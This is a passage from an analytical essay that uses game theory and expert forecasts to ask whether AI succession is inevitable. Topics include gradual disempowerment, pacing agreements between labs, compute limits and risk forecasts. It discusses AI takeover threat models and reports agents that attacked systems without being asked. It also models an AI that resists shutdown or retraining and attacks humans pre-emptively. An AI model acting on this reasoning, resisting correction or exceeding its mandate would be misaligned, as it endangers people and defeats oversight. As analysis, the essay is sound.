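If B holds back, A does best by holding back too, because 4 is more than 3. If B races, A does best by racing, because 2 is more than 0. The same goes for B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then

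value to A of holding back = 4q

value to A of racing = 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2

Holding back has a higher expected payoff than racing when q, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above two-thirds. If each rival thinks q is lower than that, both will race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because it would bring a lasting military advantage, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0, and the same is true for B. Racing is now worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q for every possible q, so trusting the other side to hold back no longer gives either one a reason to hold back.

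People who say that competition makes succession inevitable are usually assuming that the payoff for racing while the rival holds back is 5, not 3. If it is 3, the rivals need only a believable promise to hold back. If it is 5, somebody also has to change the payoffs, which may be possible. A penalty of between 1 and 2 for racing turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which each side does better to hold back if the other does. A penalty of more than 2 makes holding back the better choice even against a rival who races.

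Rivals who expect to face the same choice repeatedly can impose the penalty themselves, by each threatening to race forever once the other has raced. With these numbers, this threat deters racing if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. A race to superintelligence may be different, because the loser might never get another round.

### From Moravec to Moloch

Hans Moravec made the competitive argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought societies compete much as organisms do, and that those that automate will be richer and stronger than those that don't. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he argued, it would fall to hostile armies or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would no longer matter much to the world. This outcome is the 0 in the table for holding back against a racer.

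He also considered a pact in which all of humanity gave up technological progress. He thought this unlikely, but his main objection was that humanity would then almost certainly die out, because it would eventually face a plague or an asteroid it couldn't stop. That objection doesn't apply to a narrower ban on AI systems that people can't switch off, because such a ban would still allow vaccines and rockets.

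Groups that decline a technology don't always disappear, either. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the Amish, who still exist despite the pressures of the modern economy. But they live in a country whose army and courts protect them, and they have little say in how it is run.

The blogger Scott Alexander generalised the argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes people sacrifice what they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters their waste, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn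 $699, so the others switch theirs off too, and profits fall back to zero.

Where human supervision slows a company down, it is like the filter. Companies drop it to get ahead, but the advantage disappears once they have all dropped it.

The fish farms are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and the familiar solution is a law requiring filters. Alexander counts this kind of coordination among the things that have protected human values so far. Another is that competitors have always depended on human bodies and minds, which limits how badly they can treat people. He expects technology to weaken that protection, and his remedy is a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. That would itself be a form of AI succession, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants people to stay in charge.

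### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when competitors no longer depend on people. The term refers to humans losing influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement step by step, without a sudden takeover. This can happen without any AI system seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues think two things keep institutions serving people's interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

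In the *economy*, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for work. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI systems do the work instead, that money goes elsewhere. Employers would have ordinary reasons to switch, since AI systems can work all night, copies are cheap, and nobody has to pay them a minimum wage. Expecting automation could also speed it up. A student may not spend six years training for a job that AI might soon do, which would leave employers with fewer qualified people when they decide whether to automate it.

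People might live well at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, they have plenty of money from dividends or state payments, but AI systems make most economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

In *culture*, ideas have always needed people to spread them. This limits the damage they can do, because a community with a ruinous ideology tends to fail, and the ideology fails with it. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so a harmful idea could eventually spread without people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later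 models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and people would welcome most of the cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues expect. For example, an AI companion can offer unlimited patience, which many people can't easily find in a friend.

A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed governments to become more responsive to their citizens. Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes tend to be less responsive. AI could give every government a similar source of income, as well as police and soldiers who never refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

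Kulveit and colleagues think that if people rely on one of these institutions to protect them from the others, the others can just as easily influence it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, at a time when the government no longer depends on them.

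### How convincing is this?

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that ownership is enough to keep power. But the landowners lost their power to other people, and many of them stayed rich for generations.

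Another objection is that humans can't lose control if engineers can make each AI system do what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions. For example, a thousand managers might each tell an AI to cut costs, and the AIs might do so by replacing workers, who could then no longer afford the companies' products.

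Norway weakens the comparison with oil states. It gets a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, which suggests that people who already have political influence can keep it after a government stops needing their taxes. Similarly, few employers need retired people, but politicians court their votes. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run it and pensioners live among people who work.

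*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, since mass unemployment or political collapse could stop the building of chip factories. Kulveit and colleagues think many small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap, would be enough for people to lose their influence, but their argument requires those improvements to continue until AI systems can do nearly everything people do.

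They present all of this as a risk that people should avert. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but they believe people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others. So the remedies depend on rivals agreeing, as in the table.

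### Could the leading companies slow down together?

Restraint is easier because few companies are racing. Suppose one company that keeps racing is enough to undo the others' restraint, and a company will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will. If it has two rivals who decide independently, it must believe each is about 82 per cent likely to hold back, because 0.82² is about two-thirds. With nine rivals, the figure rises to about 96 per cent.

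In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed a slowdown (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, after which the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

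Anthropic has since held back a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

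So a company in the race can hold back alone without ruin, at least while its lead lasts. But this is weak evidence of a general slowdown, because Anthropic delayed partly in its own interest, to protect its models from theft. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

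Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. A freeze is worth more to the leader than to a company that expects to catch up, so the real payoffs are less equal than the 4 and 4 in the table. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

*Fear of losing control* may do the most to change the game. The 5 in the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If there is a probability p that it loses control, and that outcome is worth 0 to it, then

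value of racing alone = 5 × (1 − p)

This falls below 4 once p is more than 20 per cent. At 30 per cent it is 3.5, and the rivals are in an assurance game. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Someone who agrees with them would see no benefit in building it first.

Amodei became more afraid after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. But fear makes restraint possible only if the rivals all share it and know that they do. A company that puts p at 5 per cent still values racing alone at 4.75, so it will race.

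*Liability* could lower the prize too, if courts made developers pay for the harm their systems caused. This works best for accidents whose damages a company can afford. A firm with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that in court, whether the damage is $200 billion or $20 trillion, and after a succession there might be no human court to sue in. Governments could partly address these limits by fining companies for near misses or making them buy insurance.

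Verification could address the lack of trust between competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how they allocate their computing power. Evaluators working inside each company could check the figures. That might be enough between two American companies, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's inspectors work inside its best laboratory.

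### What should a limit measure?

A slowdown also needs a measure of progress to limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. Companies would agree not to go past a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors.

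The figures themselves do not suggest restraint. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

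Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees problems with a limit on loss alone. Such a limit leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. If companies limited only the earlier stage, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures, including how well a model can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new models.

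Many proposals for an international agreement rely on limiting computing power, because a few companies make the chips. Kaplan's article also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law on frontier AI covers only models above that figure. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

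In backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong discussion, the original poster called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. One commenter replied that a secret project would be easier than people had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most" models, and that the strongest ones may well have needed more.

Performing 10^26 operations would keep about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a little over three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, and nobody can run that many chips in a basement. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. If it fell to a third each year, then after four years the same job would take 3^4 = 81 times less computing power, or about 370 chips running for the same length of time.

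A limit on chips would also slow some of that progress. Kaplan thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A small secret project would miss most of that benefit.

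So Kaplan's figures are good evidence against a fixed limit on computing power, but weaker evidence against such limits in general. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly and watch research as well as training. That would give them a limited time to agree on something better.

### America, China and models anyone can download

A pause by American companies alone could last only about as long as their lead over China. Amodei argues partly on these grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons for not wanting to stop. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it would no longer be a good reason if China stopped too.

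The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In September, fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between President Trump and President Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

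None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build, but it does show that both governments see some results they would rather avoid together, which an assurance game requires. American controls on chip exports to China lengthen the American lead, and so the time the United States could pause without losing it, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

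Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make an agreement harder. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. Since nobody can recall a published model, an agreement would have to cover the release of new models as well as their training. It would also have to start before an open model was capable of taking control. But someone who downloads a model still needs a great many chips to train a much better one, which means that far fewer parties could advance the frontier than can use existing models.

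### What competition makes inevitable

Because of competition, a single actor may well be unable to prevent succession. If Anthropic closed, or the United States banned advanced AI within its borders, others would probably keep developing it. Competition may also make succession highly probable under present incentives. That depends on whether an actor gains more by racing while others hold back than by holding back too, and frightened rivals may come to think it doesn't.

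Competition doesn't make succession impossible to stop. In both games in the table, A and B could together reach a result they would prefer to the race. To show that nobody could stop succession, one would also have to show that rivals could never make and enforce an agreement, and the mixed record of past attempts at technological restraint doesn't establish that. Alternatively, one could argue that any agreement would eventually fail, since it has to hold every year and a racer may need to succeed only once.

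## How likely is succession over the long run?

Whether rivals will ever agree to hold back, and for how long, is a matter of probability. So are the steps of Sutton's argument, although he told Patel that all four seem "clear and sure to happen". Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity will go on lacking a common authority. If so, they think it 95 per cent likely that researchers will work out intelligence, then 90 per cent likely that they will go on to superintelligence, and then 80 per cent likely that the superintelligent systems will end up in charge. The chance that all four steps hold is

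0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

These figures are only illustrative, but four steps that are each likely can lead to a conclusion that is only slightly more likely than not. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, this person would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each step. It is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that sure about the future of world politics, or about how minds that nobody has built will behave.

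### Is 62 per cent too low?

Some people who forecast AI distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to get through six stages with at best an even chance at each. By the following spring Trump had got through four of them. Silver's method would then have given him 25 per cent, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him 74 per cent. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such estimates usually come out too low, because forecasters underestimate how much they would change their minds about the later stages if the early ones went through. They also prefer middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages, and they overlook other routes to the same result.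 Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump never had to win the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage, because he already had enough delegates.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says it makes people think through the steps, and that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. That seems right, since multiplying the probabilities is correct if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened, and one famous failure is weak evidence that people can't do it well.

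Two of Yudkowsky's complaints apply to the 62 per cent. If researchers have built superintelligence and governments still haven't united to restrain it, governments are probably bad at restraint, so 80 per cent may be too low for the last step. Raising it to 90 per cent brings the product to 69 per cent. Succession could also happen even if one of the steps fails. People might gradually hand their decisions to AI systems no cleverer than themselves, or a world government might put an AI in charge on purpose. If succession has a 30 per cent chance in those cases, its total probability is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.3, or about 73 per cent.

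Adding routes can mislead people too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Someone who gives each of seven independent routes a 10 per cent chance will conclude that there is a 52 per cent chance of at least one happening. If the right figure for each is 3 per cent, that chance is only 19 per cent.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5 per cent chance that AI systems would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. With lower and higher probabilities for the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, so he warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His estimate doesn't contradict the 62 per cent, because it stops at 2070 and excludes any handover that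 people choose.

### Does everything possible happen eventually?

Believers in inevitability may reply that dates don't matter, because anything possible will happen if you wait long enough. If succession has the same chance p of happening every year, then

chance within n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent over a century and over 99 per cent in 500 years. The arithmetic is fine, but it depends on the yearly chance never falling, and "it is possible every year" doesn't imply that. Suppose instead that the chance starts at 1 per cent and shrinks steadily, halving every 20 years. All the yearly chances from now to the end of time then add up to only about 0.29, and

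chance that succession ever happens ≈ 1 − e^(−0.29) ≈ 25 per cent

| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Stays the same | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 25% | over 99% | over 99% |

The three cases look much alike after 20 years, so we could not tell which one we were in even from a good record over the first two decades.

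If the yearly chance of succession falls more slowly, succession can be certain to happen eventually and still be unlikely for a very long time. Suppose the chance in year n were 1 per cent divided by n. The yearly chances would add up without limit, so succession would be certain eventually, but the chance of it happening within the first million years would be only about 13 per cent.

Several things could make the yearly chance fall. Treaty inspectors could get better at their work, just as airlines and regulators made flying much safer over several decades. Engineers might learn to build AI systems that reliably accept correction, and people could use those to catch systems that don't. An agreement that had lasted 50 years might be harder to break than a new one, because companies and armies would have organised themselves around it.

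But the chance could also rise. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling, more groups will be able to build one. People may also forget why they made the rules. Even success in alignment could raise the chance, since people will probably hand more decisions to systems they trust.

A permanent safeguard could also come first and prevent succession. If each had a 1 per cent chance of happening every year, succession would come first only about half the time. Anyone who argues that everything possible happens eventually has to explain why this applies to succession and not to the safeguard.

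### Forecasts of superhuman AI

Most published forecasts are about how soon AI will outperform people, not about who will be in charge afterwards. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation instead, it gave a 50% chance only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the large gap between these dates suggests they are rough guesses at best.

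For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of the 4,260 whose answers they analysed, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define the term, and fewer than 8 per cent of the people invited completed it. Still, about half of these researchers did not agree that even the technology is inevitable, and succession requires much more than the technology.

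A more recent expert panel forecast particular achievements instead. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Even so, the great majority of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

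The AI Futures Project, a group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published a new forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

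Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. It adds that the public version of METR's report omits the evidence used to rule out growth in computing power as the cause.

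The group's forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the figure to 75 per cent. But Kokotajlo then moved his date for AI that can replace human programmers to more than a year earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that change this quickly shouldn't make anyone certain of a date, but they are a good reason to take an early date seriously.

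If Lifland and colleagues are right, Sutton's two steps about research are practically certain. The product would still rise only from 62 to 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), because the doubts about politics and about whether such systems would take power would remain. If the systems arrived early, governments would have less time to unite, so the 0.9 for politics might rise too. Lifland and colleagues don't treat the outcome as settled either, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

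### Forecasts of lost control and of extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. These answers don't measure how likely succession is, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment. It may also leave out a succession in which people live comfortably, since respondents might not call that severe.

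The answers were also slightly inconsistent. Of the researchers asked about AI causing this outcome in any way, 47 per cent gave it at least a one in ten chance, compared with 51 per cent of those asked about it happening *because humans couldn't control AI*. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should have been lower. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

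Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not was taking actions to attain power, and this result bears directly on Sutton's last step.

O'Donovan and colleagues think asking researchers for probabilities like these hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are. When the team asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk. That doesn't contradict the 5 per cent median, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud or misinformation.

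Forecasting tournaments have mostly asked about extinction or mass death. The largest ended in October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, its 169 participants exchanged arguments over four months, and 80 of them were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026.

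| Who answered | Event | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse without recovery | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse without recovery | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
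| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

The concerned group's figure is more than 160 times the sceptics', so presenting a single number as the expert view means choosing a side. The 2026 figures suggest that the risk depends heavily on the pace of progress, but the median expert thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely even in the rapid case.

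None of these figures estimates how likely succession is. AI systems could take control of the future without killing anyone, and a plague that terrorists designed with AI could kill a tenth of humanity without putting any AI in charge. So a low forecast of extinction doesn't show that succession is unlikely, and a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 doesn't show that succession is close.

The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would fall far short of preventing succession, but it would show that at least one major government was willing to step in.

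### Twenty years or a thousand?

Some of the disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Someone can consistently think that succession is unlikely soon and almost certain eventually. If the chance of succession were a constant 1 per cent a year, it would be 18 per cent likely in the next 20 years and practically certain within 1,000.

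Sutton's argument supports the long-run claim much better, since his last step is that the most intelligent agents gain power "over time". His conclusion also covers augmented humans, and people seem unlikely to leave their minds and bodies unaltered for 1,000 years. But a longer time frame makes the claim less relevant to what anyone should do now, even as it makes the claim easier to believe. Even if succession will happen eventually, that doesn't excuse people from meeting their present responsibilities.

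Succession within 20 years would affect people alive today, who can still influence the companies and governments responsible. Sutton told Patel that people have far more control over their own lives and families than over humanity's long-term future, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. This is reasonable advice about the year 3000, but succession in the 2040s would determine what happens to people's own families, which Sutton thinks they should be looking after.

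A distant succession might also be one that people choose. Suppose that by 2400 people understand minds and values far better than we do, and after decades of debate they decide to hand control to AI systems, although they could easily keep it. The prediction that succession would eventually happen would have come true, but they could have avoided it. If the succession was acceptable, that would be because they made an informed choice.

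In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but he wants humanity to choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". Someone who agrees with him can expect a voluntary handover in, say, 2400 and still try to prevent a forced one in the 2040s, because a forced handover would leave humanity with no control to hand over later.

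Even if people consented to a handover, some objections would remain. People who had grown up taking advice from AI systems might agree because those systems had persuaded them to. Some people would probably vote against the handover and lose. If nobody could reverse it, it would also bind every later generation without their consent.

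## Would resistance make the transition more violent or otherwise worse?

Some people who expect AI succession think that opposing it would only make it worse. If succession will happen whatever people do, they can still affect how it happens, and resistance may turn a peaceful handover into a war. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours because its army had no chance of winning. Germany would have occupied Denmark either way, and fighting on would have killed many more Danes.

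This argument requires only the premise that people shouldn't cause extra harm in a fight they can't win, which is much easier to believe than the premise that they should accept whatever will happen. But its conclusion is also weaker, since the Danes' reason to stop shooting was not a reason to be glad of the occupation.

Sutton makes a mild version of the argument. He told Patel that when people insist on their own plan for the world's future, others will want a different one, "and then they have conflict." According to BetaKit, he would prefer "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because they all benefit. He contrasts this with centralised control, which for him includes letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power and even attempts to align AI with people's goals.

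### War between people

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 summary of his book of the same name, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts that humans will go to war late this century over whether to build "artilects". These would be machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. His Cosmists want to build them, almost as a religion, and his Terrans want to stop them. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and the Terrans treat them as Cosmists.

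De Garis expects Terrans to begin by assassinating company heads and burning robot factories. In his scenario, they know they can't win once artilects exist, so they plan to seize power and kill millions of Cosmists before then. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, and billions of people die.

He estimates the death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from about 1 million in the Napoleonic wars to 50–100 million in the Second World War. Popper warned about this kind of trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing it. He expects humanity to split evenly because audiences at his talks do, though he adds that most people are, like him, highly ambivalent. His point about timing is more convincing. People who think they will soon be powerless have a reason to strike early, and their opponents have a reason to expect it.

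But the Cosmists could prevent this war just as well as the Terrans could, by not building artilects. De Garis calls building them inevitable "because we will choose to do it", which makes it a choice. Torres, who favours only debate and persuasion, offers the hypothesis that the handover could provoke a war, because nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to run things. The share who object is a guess, but a large and determined minority would be enough. So the risk of war is a reason for developers to stop as well as a reason for their opponents to give in.

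### War between people and AI

In Rifat's account of the Toronto panel, Sutton also said that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. He argued that people and free AIs could live together, since people with different goals already do.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein explain why AIs without rights might fight. They imagine an AI about as capable as people, with goals that differ from its owner's. The owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, because the AI spends expensive computing power on its own goals. The law would support the owner, since the AI is property. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and also to disable anyone who would help the owner, which could mean most of humanity. Neither side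 can safely launch a limited attack, because the other would hit back.

The table gives the value of each result to the AI, then to humans.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack although both would be better off if neither did. "Attack" here includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, which companies already do whenever they replace a model.

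Some obvious remedies don't work in this game. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything. A contract not to fight is useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

A law against deleting AIs is more promising. Suppose it makes obeying worth 1,500 to an AI that humans exploit, and leaves the humans with 3,500. The AI obeys, because fighting would get it only 1,000. Humans also do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law can't prevent conflict. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AI alone, and then it would attack. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger.

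Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal that small, and both sides gain from it. In their model each side gains 3 from every trade, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack.

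That makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the game is now an assurance game. If the AI thinks humans will keep the peace with probability q, then

value of trading = q × total value of the trades

value of attacking = 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

If the trades are worth 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9 per cent sure of peace before trading is the better choice. If they are worth 6,000, it has to be 50 per cent sure, and if they are worth 10,000, about 17 per cent. An AI that expects an attack therefore has more reason to attack first, so Sutton is right that fear can be dangerous. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes the same point about a similar game.

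### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence. But European countries traded heavily with one another in 1914 and went to war anyway.

Their model also leaves out the risk that trade will end. If each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, and large enough gains from each trade would make trading the better choice. But the model also assumes that a side which trades for years and then attacks gets no more than one that attacks at once. A real AI could keep what it had earned and spend it on the attack.

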